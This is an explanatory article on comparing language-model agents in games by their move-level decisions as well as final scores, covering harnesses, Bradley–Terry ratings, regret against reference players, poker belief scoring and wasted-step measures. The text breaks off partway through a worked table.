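# Comparing language-model agents in games by their decisions, not only their final scores

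## What a final score records and what it leaves out

Researchers test language models with games because a game requires a long series of connected decisions and ends in a result that needs no interpretation. Current examples include chess, poker, the real-time war game StarCraft and the card game Slay the Spire. Researchers usually compare two models by that result, the *final score*, which may be a win or a loss, a points total, or a count of levels solved. They can also measure what happened during the game. How much those measures add depends on what the final score already contains. Understanding that requires knowing how a language model plays a game and how researchers turn its results into a ranking.

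### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move a piece by itself. Software called the *harness* sends the model a description of the game's current state, picks the move out of the reply and carries it out. This loop repeats from the new state, perhaps after an opponent's move. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and move parser, and together with the model it makes up the *agent*. A *step* is one pass through the loop, consisting of the state the agent saw and the action it took. A *trajectory* is the full ordered record of states and actions in one game.

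*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a harness for chess, on a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle. Each turn, the model receives the position in a standard one-line notation and all the moves so far, and must answer with a single move. The harness does not list the legal moves. If the model proposes an illegal move, the harness tells it only that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts the model loses the game. In poker, the platform's harness checks or folds for the model after a second illegal action. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes every legal move in the prompt. A model that loses track of the board can therefore forfeit a chess game in *Game Arena* but keep playing in *BotzoneBench*.

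A harness can also do far more than pass messages. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, the blogger Kenny (2026) describes spending part of January building one by hand for NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, and watching a series of models struggle. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, which sent key presses in batches, used helper code for tedious chores and kept the model's memory in files. The model won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Both the model and the harness had changed since January, so the win alone does not show how much each contributed. A game result belongs to the whole agent, model and harness together, even when a leaderboard lists only the model.

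An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A language model's policy is usually partly random because the model samples its words, so it can make different moves in the same position. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a trajectory gives one draw from $\pi$ for each state the agent reached and no information about the others.

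Many games also involve chance, through shuffles and dice. A *seed* is the number that starts a game's random-number generator, so two games with the same seed get the same shuffle. Li and colleagues used the same 32 seeds for every match-up and had each model play every seat equally often. In Game Arena's poker, each 100-hand sequence of deals is played twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped. These methods remove much of the luck, but not all of it. Games that start with the same deal diverge as soon as a player acts differently, and fixing the game's seed doesn't control the randomness in the model's own replies.

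### From results to rankings

The win rate is the simplest summary, but even that depends on how draws are counted. Suppose an agent wins 10 games, draws 20 and loses 2. Li and colleagues leave draws out, which gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. Most rating systems count a draw as half a win, which gives 20 out of 32, or 62.5%.

Games with points raise a different difficulty, because a player's rank can depend on whether one counts points or matches won. Game Arena measures poker in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands. Grok 4 came third of ten models on that measure, at +27.1, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Its high average came from large margins in a few pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player by points.

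Win rates also mislead when agents face different opponents, since beating a weak one counts for as much as beating a strong one. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, or a 91% chance. Elo's system adjusts ratings after every game, but the leaderboards discussed here fit all the games at once by finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

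In that fit, each agent's expected score against the opponents it met equals its actual score, with a draw counted as half a win. The ratings therefore depend only on how often each pair met and each agent's total score. The agents' moves affect the ratings only through those totals.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, apply this to 39 models and ten games on Game Arena, including chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a word-association game for teams. They reduce each of 147,015 episodes to a loss, a draw or a win, scored 0, 0.5 or 1. An episode is usually one game, but in poker it is a match of 100 hands. They weight each result by one over the number of results in its game, so that every game has the same total weight. Because there are 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess games, one chess result weighs about 3.4 times as much as one poker result. To estimate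 the margin of error, they draw 500 random samples from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, and refit the ratings to each sample.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424.1 (95% interval 416.2 to 431.6). Gemini 4 Argon follows at 361.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356.1, and their intervals overlap. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon is perhaps smaller than it sounds, since the formula converts it to an expected score of 59%.

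A rating has meaning only within its own table. Adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction, so each leaderboard has to choose a zero point, and each has its own field of players. GPT-6 Astra is rated 313.3 in the ten-game table and 796.7 in *TextCraft* (2026), a benchmark built on a text-only strategy game. It won 96 of its 100 games there, and the interval on its rating runs from 681 to 1,053 because four losses provide little evidence of how far above the field it is. An agent with no losses has no finite best-fitting rating, since a higher value always fits slightly better. *TextCraft* avoids this problem by adding a hundredth of an imaginary game, split evenly, to every pair of players.

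Plomecka and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that one number can summarize a model's strength across games. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3, which predicts an almost even contest. But Opus 5 won their match-ups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker, 118 to 82. Their rating method also relies on strength being transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is stronger than C. The poker results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't fit any single scale of this kind. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher.

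The ten-game leaderboard cost $1.44 million in model fees, even though a scheduler saved about 62% of the cost of a uniform schedule by running fewer matches between models whose order was already clear. A poker match cost roughly $35 and took about 258 model calls on each side, but it entered the ranking only as one of three possible values.

In BotzoneBench, Li and colleagues avoid one weakness of such tables, their dependence on which other models are playing. Each model plays conventional game programs, arranged in a ladder for each of eight games. The program at level 0 makes random legal moves, and each later level typically beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games at its current level. Because the programs stay the same, levels should remain comparable over time. The amount of testing also grows with the number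 of models rather than the number of pairs, which is 741 for 39 models. But levels cannot be compared across games, because some ladders are longer and steeper than others.

BotzoneBench and Game Arena ranked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in opposite orders at chess. On BotzoneBench's ladder, GPT-5.2 got past level 1, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview won no games. In Game Arena's chess table, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1,325 points and GPT-5.2 fourth with 933, a gap that predicts Gemini would score about 90% against GPT-5.2. The harnesses differ in how they handle legal moves, the opponents differ, and Li and colleagues acknowledge large gaps between the levels of their chess ladder. Any of these could be the cause, but the final scores can't show which, because they record a loss through repeated illegal moves the same way as a loss to a better plan.

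### Two current results

StarCraft: Brood War is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies without taking turns. For *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had coding agents play it against each other in 171 matches. OpenAI's Codex with the Astra model, at the effort setting "xhigh", won all 18 of its games. The totals fit a field of nineteen systems that each played every other once, which would mean Codex beat all the others. After watching the replays, Swerdlow judged that no model had played above beginner level and that a human beginner using one well-known early attack would have beaten all of them.

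That is one observer's opinion, and the benchmark included no games against people to test it, but the details make it plausible. Codex often split the work among subagents that hardly communicated, so the one controlling the army sent each new unit into battle alone while the others planned a larger force. Its most successful tactic was sending a single worker to harass the enemy base, which worked because the opposing agents spent dozens of seconds thinking about it and did nothing else. In one match, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a fighting unit. An unbeaten record against such opponents ranks an agent first in the group but doesn't show how well the group plays.

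Swerdlow also charts what each side owned as the games went on. Five minutes in, Claude Fable averaged 16.7 workers to Astra's 14.7, and had slightly more buildings but a slightly smaller army. These counts, which the win column leaves out, show that Astra did not get ahead of Fable in the table through a bigger early economy.

In Slay the Spire, a single player climbs a tower fight by fight, adding cards to a deck along the way, and one death ends the run. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark on the game called SpireClimb. In October, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reported that the best models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models were struggling to beat the game at all (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *AlphaDefect* (2026), a November paper on a specialised program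 for the sequel, gives more precise figures from the October report. The best result at the easiest setting was 98%, and at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2 it was 35%. Top human players reportedly win at least 80% of runs at the highest difficulty of either game. A purpose-built engine can match them, at least with one of the original game's characters. In *Amber Eye*, the programmer 8e9f recorded 90 wins in 100 runs with that character at the hardest setting.

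So whether models have nearly mastered the same game or lose it four times out of five depends on the chosen difficulty setting. Neither result is much use for comparing agents in detail. A 98% win rate leaves almost no room for a better agent to score higher. At 20%, four runs in five are recorded only as losses, whether the agent died in an early fight or in front of the last boss. Those runs are also long. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made a median of 395 decisions per game in the sequel.

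The record of play shows how the runs were lost. The games journalist Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, wrote about a study in which current models at the hardest setting had the most trouble late in the run and died from playing too safely. That finding is more useful for improving an agent than the 20% figure.

Trajectories can supply four kinds of information that the final score lacks. The first is the quality of each move compared with the best move available. A strong program can judge this even when every player in the tournament is weak, so it could provide the measure missing from the Brood War table. The second is each side's standing during play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed their games with a chess engine and found the models roughly level in the opening but far apart from the middle of the game on. The third is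 how often an agent drops one plan for another. The fourth, which requires trajectories from several games, is whether an average comes from steady play or from a mix of good games and collapses.

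## Scoring each move against a reference player

To judge a single move, researchers need something to compare it with. They use a *reference player*, which can be a solver that has worked out the whole game, a chess engine or another strong program. From it they get a value $Q(s,a)$ for each available action: the result the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and both sides then play as the reference player would. The *regret* of a move is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken:

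$$r(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

The *agreement rate* is the share of steps on which the agent picks an action that the reference player ranks best, so it ignores the size of errors.

Suppose two agents each make ten moves, with values measured as the probability of winning. Agent A gives up 0.03 on every move. Agent B finds the best move nine times and gives up 0.30 on the other one. Both lose 0.30 in total, an average regret of 0.03 per move, but A's agreement rate is 0% and B's is 90%. A developer would look for different faults in the two agents. A slightly misjudges ordinary positions, while B plays perfectly except for one large mistake, which it may have made because it lost track of a piece. The agreement rate can also mislead, because an agent whose every move was 0.001 worse than the best one would score 0% despite playing almost perfectly.

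Chess engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and *centipawn loss* is regret in that unit. A loss of a given size matters much more in a level game than in a decided one, so the chess site Lichess converts an evaluation of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

A player who goes from level to 300 centipawns behind sees their winning chances drop from 50% to 25%. A player who goes from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 700 ahead drops only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Lichess calls a drop of at least 10 percentage points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder. By those cut-offs, agent B blundered once and agent A made no errors.

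### Chess, tic-tac-toe and Nim

In a two-player game without chance, regret and the final result are two sides of one account. If $v_0$ is the value of the opening position to the agent and $v_T$ is its final result, then

$$v_T = v_0 - (\text{agent's total regret}) + (\text{opponent's total regret}).$$

This is exact if the values are exact, and approximate if they are an engine's estimates. Games with chance need a further term for luck, which luck-adjusted winnings try to remove. Because the result gives only the difference between the two totals, how much information the move scores add depends on the opponent, and two studies cover the extremes.

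*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had more than 50 models play against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Each model could ask for the board and the legal moves before choosing, but it normally did not see the earlier moves of the game. The paper scored some of the play with the engine Stockfish and the Lichess cut-offs. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and played Stockfish's first choice on 4.1%. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves and played Stockfish's first choice on 10.8%. At medium effort, it blundered on 4.2% and played the first choice on 19.5%.

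They then added the list of previous moves to the prompt. The blunder rate of o4-mini at low effort fell from 11.2% to 1.6%, but its score against the random player, counting draws as half, only rose from 73.3% to 76.7%, or one extra point in 30 games. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%, and its score rose more, from 61.7% to 75.0%. A random player makes so many mistakes that a blunder against it rarely decides the game. o4-mini at low effort often failed to checkmate its opponent. In a larger set of 74 games under the standard prompt, 28% ran to the move limit and 18% ended in stalemate.

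The scoring method partly hides that weakness. Kolasani and colleagues score every forced mate as 1,000 centipawns, so an agent that misses a mate but stays 700 centipawns ahead loses less than five percentage points. It can keep missing mates this way for dozens of moves without any of them counting as an inaccuracy.

These rates describe the models of 2025, and newer models almost certainly play better. The best agent in LLM CHESS, o3 at low effort, had an estimated rating of 758 on the chess.com scale, where the average player had 611. In mid-November 2026, the leaderboard chessbenchllm rated o3 at 1334, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, though Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, with an interval from 2038 to 2449. The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable, because chessbenchllm uses a Lichess scale and, unlike LLM CHESS, includes the move history in every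 prompt. But o3 appears in both, and GPT-6 Astra is more than 600 points above it on the chessbenchllm scale.

An agreement rate also needs a human or program baseline, because some positions are much harder than others. Epoch AI runs a set of chess puzzles, each with a single best move to find. It gave a sample of them to players rated roughly 1700 to 2400, and the two highest scorers got 75%. An agent that scored 75% on these puzzles would be impressive. But a low rate of agreement with the engine's first choice may mean very little in a won game against a random opponent, where many moves win easily.

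At the other extreme is a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, built a benchmark called PlyBench around games small enough for a complete search. Two of them are tic-tac-toe and Nim, in which players take objects from piles. A move counts as optimal if the search could have chosen it, so ties do the agent no harm. They leave out positions in which every move is optimal. In August 2026 they reported these results for tic-tac-toe against the perfect opponent, with 100 games per model:

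| Model | Optimal moves | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 |

The two columns give the same information. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play, so a single error against a perfect opponent loses the game. Every move after that loses equally, so it isn't scored. Each agent can therefore make at most one scored error per game, and its error count equals the number of games it lost. GPT-5 mini's error rate of 7.8% is its 16 lost games divided by about 205 scored moves.

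The stronger models have little left to gain here. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games and GPT-5.4 drew 96, though GLM-5.2 drew only 91.

A move score also covers only the positions an agent reached against one opponent, so two agents' scores are properly comparable only if they faced similar positions. In Nim, GPT-5 mini played 99.3% of its scored moves correctly against the perfect opponent and won 49 of the 50 games it could have won. But it lost 12 of 100 games to a random player that four other models beat every time. It must have gone wrong in positions that never came up against the perfect opponent.

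An exact solver still has the advantage of depending only on the structure of the game. Rada and Lisý could therefore disguise tic-tac-toe as a contest to collect three numbers with a given sum and score it the same way. In one version, GPT-5 nano fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 95.6% to 99.1%. Other disguises hurt other models. Poor recall of a familiar board would not produce this pattern by itself.

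### Scoring the steps of the agent's reasoning

Regret measures how bad a move was but doesn't explain why it was bad. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tried to find the reason in an earlier benchmark, *GAMEBoT*, by having 17 models play eight games and answer two or three questions before each move. In Surround, where each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model had to read the neighbouring cells, list the possible moves and state whether each one led to a path of at least ten empty cells. A program computed the right answers.

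The step score for a game is the average accuracy over its questions. When one answer is much more common than the others, Lin and colleagues instead use the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses. The outcome score is the reward earned divided by the maximum possible reward, and ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-4o had the highest average step score (0.52) and outcome score (0.42), and models with higher step scores generally had higher outcome scores.

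In some cases, though, a model's step score did not match its results. At Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest step score, 0.97, but an outcome of only 0.12. It predicted the ball's position correctly, then tried to centre its paddle exactly there. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle swung back and forth and missed. At poker, LLaMA3.1-70b had a respectable 0.47 for its steps but −0.23 for its results, because it occasionally mistook two pair for a full house and bet everything. Gemini-Pro got only 0.10 for its steps but had the third-best poker result, 0.40, so the questions clearly did not capture whatever was winning it chips.

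The prompt that asks GAMEBoT's questions also gives strategic advice, and it changes how the model plays. GPT-4o with this prompt beat GPT-4o with a bare request for a move in 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe. GAMEBoT's step scores therefore measure a model that has been given advice, and they may not carry over to the same model in an ordinary harness.

### What counts as a good move when cards are hidden

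In poker, the value of a call depends on cards the agent can't see. Good players also vary their actions deliberately, since a player who only bets good hands is easy to read. The usual reference player follows an *equilibrium policy*. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

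Solvers find such a policy by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays both sides of the game. For each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the policy it was using, and it shifts probability towards the actions with the largest totals. The average policy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. CFR+ is a faster variant.

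Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot, gets one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose the agent holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to have the jack or the king. At equilibrium it always bets the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, so by Bayes' rule

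$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

This updated probability, 0.75 for the king and 0.25 for the jack, is the *equilibrium posterior*. An agent that ignored the bet would still say 0.5 and 0.5. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart two such beliefs $p$ and $q$ are:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

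Here the distance is half the sum of 0.25 and 0.25, or 0.25. That is the probability the agent would have to move from the jack to the king. The distance ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no overlap.

The agent's stated belief also determines which action is best. Calling risks one chip and wins the three in the pot if the opponent is bluffing. If the agent puts the chance of a bluff at 50%, calling is worth $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ chip more than folding, so folding would be inconsistent with its belief. *Belief–action consistency* is the share of steps on which the agent's action is a best response to its stated belief. Choosing between calling and folding by coin flip would be consistent half the time, so the measure is hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison.

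At the true equilibrium posterior, calling is worth $0.25 \times 3 - 0.75 \times 1 = 0$, the same as folding. An equilibrium policy mixes only actions that are equally good against the equilibrium opponent, so regret can miss faults in these games. An agent that always folds the queen has zero regret on every such step, yet an opponent who noticed could bluff with every jack. We could detect this fault only by looking at the agent's probabilities over many similar steps.

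### Three small models in five games

Kingston, Singh and Blair published the most thorough scoring of this kind in *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026). They tested three small open-weight models: Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), OLMo-2 (13 billion) and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion). The models played Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting. They also played Goofspiel, in which both players bid cards at the same time; Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice they can only partly see; and Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden stones, on a two-by-two board.

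The models played four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by self-play, one that follows the CFR+ policy, and one that computes the best reply to a CFR+ player. (In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, this last opponent only played a fixed fallback policy.) The main runs contain 1.19 million model decisions. At each step, the harness prompted the model for an action and then, in a separate call, for its belief about the opponent's hidden state. The second call included the same game state as the first but not the chosen action.

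Kingston and colleagues scored eight properties. A *cell* is one model in one game against one opponent, which makes 60 cells.

| Property | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Play before and after renaming the actions | Outside Dark Hex, distances of up to 0.21 (Qwen), 0.38 (OLMo) and 0.19 (Mistral) |
| Adaptivity | Gap to the best reply early and late in 2,000 hands, with memory | No clear change in any of 30 readings |
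| Randomisation | The agent's regret and a random player's regret | Over three memory settings, better than random in 100 of 180 readings and worse in 39 |
| Payoff sensitivity | Play before and after rescaling all payoffs | Average distances of 0.12 (Qwen), 0.08 (OLMo) and 0.02 (Mistral) |
| Calibration | Error of the stated probabilities and of always stating equal odds | Better than equal odds in 30 of 41 usable cells |
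| Sequential rationality | Distance from the reference in positions it almost never reaches | Closer than a random player in three readings, farther in three, unclear in three |
| Belief | Stated belief and equilibrium posterior; action and stated belief | Distances of 0.250 to 0.288; consistency of 0.390 to 0.528 |
| Value of information | Share of the available information value that the agent captured, in Dark Hex only | 0.43 for Mistral, close to random play; nothing informative for the other two |

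The null result for adaptivity is probably due to a flaw in the measure. Kingston and colleagues also ran a program built to adapt to its opponent, and it too scored within 0.04 of zero in 18 of 20 match-ups. Against the opponent that always bets, the program had already adapted within the first hundred hands, but the measure compared the first thousand hands with the second thousand.

The models did poorly on beliefs. Their stated beliefs were closer to the equilibrium posterior than equal odds, which would have been 0.342 to 0.353 away. But an agent that stated the odds at its first decision and never updated them would have been 0.167 to 0.180 away, closer than any of the three models. The models' averages also overstate their accuracy, because the starting odds are often correct at the first decision of a hand. On later steps, the stated beliefs were 0.420 to 0.428 from the posterior.

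The models' actions matched their stated beliefs only a little better than chance. With no memory of earlier hands, the models put 0.390 (OLMo), 0.431 (Mistral) and 0.528 (Qwen) of their action probability on a best response to the belief they had stated. Choosing at random would have given 0.361 to 0.376.

Some of this agreement is coincidence, because an action that never changes will sometimes be the right one. To find such cases, Kingston and colleagues grouped each agent's steps by seat and legal actions, then checked whether its action ever changed with the state within each group. In 14 of the 60 cells, the agent never saw two different prompts within a group, and in another 8 the reference player's top choice never varied. A good player would vary its action in the remaining 38 cells, but in 10 of them the model never did. Mistral, for example, never varied its action in Leduc poker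 against any opponent. It still chose the same action when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so it was not just picking the first one listed.

In cells where the action was constant on fewer than half of the steps, consistency was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo. Qwen's result is the most reliable because it comes from twelve cells, while Mistral and OLMo had only four each.

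### Withheld scores and a second temperature

A program can compute a belief score even for a model that isn't responding to the game, so Kingston and colleagues withhold some scores. They withhold a cell's belief scores if it has fewer than 30 usable records or if the scoring program cannot line up the two beliefs. They also withhold them if the equilibrium posterior changes within some group of steps while the model plays the same action and states the same belief throughout. This check requires a group with at least two different prompts, and they withhold the scores if there isn't one. The withheld scores still appear in the tables, with the reason beside them.

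The rule removed 19 of the 60 cells, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. In 12 of these, the opponent always played the same way and the game has no chance events, so the model kept seeing the same hand. Two more had too few distinct games. The other five failed the check, which is a finding about the models.

The rule is fairly lenient because a cell fails only if both the action and the belief stay fixed. Qwen's highest consistency in any game, 0.65, comes from a Goofspiel cell that passed even though its action never changed. Anyone using these numbers should look at the responsive cells first.

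Kingston and colleagues also repeated the experiment at a second temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words. The main runs used 0, where the model always gives its most likely reply. At 0.2, the belief results barely changed, with distances of 0.252 to 0.298 and consistency of 0.402 to 0.535. But the number of cells with a completely fixed action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50, and OLMo in Kuhn poker went from always fixed to never fixed. An earlier version of the prompt had also produced nearly the opposite ranking of OLMo and Mistral in that game. The beliefs were weak at both temperatures, but the fixed actions depended on the combination of model, prompt and temperature, so "Mistral ignores its cards" would be a poor summary of the results.

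### When the reference player is the wrong standard

An equilibrium policy is safe against an unknown opponent but often not the most profitable against a weak one. Suppose the agent in the Kuhn poker example holds the queen against an opponent that always bets. The bet now carries no information, so even odds are correct and the agent should always call, which gains one chip on average compared with folding. Measured against the equilibrium, however, that agent has a belief error of 0.25, and its policy differs from the reference, which folds the queen at least a third of the time. An agent that had worked out its opponent perfectly would therefore look like one that had failed to update. Chess has a milder form of this problem, since an engine marks down a trap that it can refute, even if the actual opponent falls for it every time.

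Distance from the equilibrium also exaggerates how much an agent loses. Kingston and colleagues found that the chosen action was within 0.01 payoff units of the best one on 80% of steps in Kuhn poker, 87% in Leduc poker and 51% in Goofspiel. Where a solver supplies values, regret measures the loss better, while distance is more useful for spotting an agent that has become predictable.

Belief–action consistency also has a weakness, because the belief comes from a separate question. The belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent that no one can exploit and set out the update in three steps, but the action prompt did neither. The model could reasonably have assumed one opponent when it acted and another when it stated its belief. Kingston and colleagues call this the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the test with matched prompts. They also note that a model's internal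 activations can encode more accurate beliefs than the ones it states. They have shown that two outputs of the same agent disagree, which is a defect in any agent that has to explain its decisions, but they have not shown whether the agent acts against what it believes.

Game size also limits this method. Liar's Dice, the largest of the five games, has 24,576 distinct decision situations and ends within 13 moves, and CFR+ does not scale to much deeper games. Even Connect Four was too large for Rada and Lisý to score easily move by move, so they reported only results and game length. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a program that values moves by simulating random continuations, and won none. The models made 10.3 moves per game on average. A game with perfect play by both sides lasts about twice as long, so the models' mistakes began early, but the data don't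 show on which move.

No solver exists for StarCraft or Slay the Spire. A strong program can replace one, as Stockfish does in chess, but its valuations are only as good as its play, and an agent that surpassed it would lose marks wherever it chose a better move than the program's. The other option is to learn valuations from recorded games, but these estimate what usually happens next rather than the best possible result.

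## Wasted moves, loops and unwinnable positions

Some bad moves are easy to recognise without a solver or an engine. For example, an agent that walks into the same wall fifty times is wasting steps, whatever the best move may be. Detecting such moves usually requires only the trajectory and the rules, so researchers can measure them even in games that no program plays well.

### Steps that change nothing

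Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, tested language models on small arcade and puzzle games, with each game state written as a grid of text characters. GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games, and nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, played six of them. In the standard set-up, the agent sees the rules and the current grid but none of its earlier moves. A step is *meaningful* if it changes the reward or the grid:

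$$\text{meaningful}(t) = (\Delta \text{reward}_t \neq 0) \lor (\Delta \text{state}_t \neq 0).$$

The *meaningful step ratio* is the share of steps that meet this condition. Li, Lin and colleagues exclude moves that cancel each other within four steps, such as a move left straight after a move right. Without this rule, an agent that paced between two squares would score 100%, because its character moves on the grid every time. Their paper describes pacing as a typical cause of low ratios.

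That rule catches pacing but not longer loops. Walking once around the edge of a four-by-four square takes twelve steps, and no four consecutive steps include two opposite moves. If ordinary walking counts as a change, an agent could circle for the whole game with a ratio of 100%. The paper isn't entirely clear on whether walking counts, since its examples of a change are objects that appear, disappear or turn into something else. Its analysis of failures suggests that walking counts, because a non-meaningful step in that analysis, or *bump*, is one that leaves the agent in the same position. But this definition differs from the one used for the ratio. Under it, pacing contains no bumps, and firing a shot is a bump even though a missile appears on the grid.

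On average, bumps made up 46% of the steps in won games and 62% in lost ones. The longest run of bumps averaged 14 steps in won games and 137 in lost ones. The harness probably explains part of that gap, because a bump leaves the next prompt identical to the last when nothing else on the grid moves. An agent that answers this prompt with the same useless move 99% of the time will make it 99 times on average before trying something else. Li, Lin and colleagues also gave six of the models a history of play and found no significant change in win rates. But with five games per level, even a change from no wins to five on one level would not have passed their test by itself.

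Immediate reversals were slightly more common in won games (18% of steps) than in lost ones (15%), which the paper takes as a sign of exploration. The comparison pools different games and models, so the difference may only reflect which games the models could win. Still, a rule that excludes all reversals will exclude some good moves.

The paper's other new measure is *step efficiency*:

$$\text{step efficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{average steps in won games}}{\text{most steps in any game on that level}}.$$

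If an agent's wins take 50 steps on average and the longest game took 200, its efficiency is 0.75. If one more game lasts 500 steps, the efficiency rises to 0.90, although the agent's wins are no faster. The formula is undefined when an agent has no wins in a game, yet the results list an efficiency of 0.982 for GPT-4o-mini in a game it never won.

The *overall score* is the plain average of the meaningful step ratio, the win rate, the normalised reward and an inverted count of steps, which is higher for shorter games, including those where the agent dies at once. GPT-4o-mini got a higher overall score in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where it lost every game (0.398), than in Surround, where it won every game (0.349). Its meaningful step ratio was higher in Sokoban, at 45% against 22%, but that offsets less than a quarter of the difference in win rate. By the stated formula, reward and step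 count must have added up to 1.145 out of a possible 2 in Sokoban and 0.175 in Surround, but the overall score doesn't show how much came from reward and how much from step count.

Li, Lin and colleagues defend the equal weights by showing that the components are only moderately correlated, with a maximum correlation of 0.62. However, they tested this with the distance walked in place of the reward. Moderate correlation is also a better argument for reporting the four numbers separately than for weighting them equally, since their average can stay the same while some rise and others fall.

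### Redundant steps on a map

A step can also be wasteful because it leads nowhere useful. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent moves around a grid map it can't see. In each cell, the agent learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, so an agent that finds one too early must complete others elsewhere and come back. The tasks have random codes for names, so the agent can't guess their order. It must complete a goal task before it runs out of steps.

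A task is *pending* if the agent has found it and met its prerequisites but not yet completed it. A *frontier cell* is one that the agent knows it can reach but has not visited. Together these determine where the agent could sensibly be heading, and what kind of error a wasted step is:

| Situation | Sensible targets | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Frontier cells | Exploration |
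| The goal task is pending | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are pending, no frontier cells remain | Pending tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are pending, frontier cells remain | Pending tasks and frontier cells | Both |

A step is an error if it neither enters a target cell nor brings the agent closer to one. This isn't enough when there are targets on both sides, because then every step brings the agent closer to something and it could pace between them forever. Park and colleagues therefore also look at the stretch of play since the agent last made progress, which means entering a new cell or completing a pending task. They treat the path in that stretch as a network of cells and links, and compute

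$$S = c + e + n.$$

Here $c$ is the number of independent loops, which equals the number of links minus the number of cells, plus one. The term $e$ counts every passage along a link after the second, and $n$ counts every visit to a cell after the second. Allowing two passages lets the agent enter a dead end and come out again without a penalty. When there are several targets, any step that increases $S$ is an error unless it makes progress.

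Suppose an agent paces in a corridor of three cells that it has already explored:

| Step | Cell | $c$ | $e$ | $n$ | $S$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
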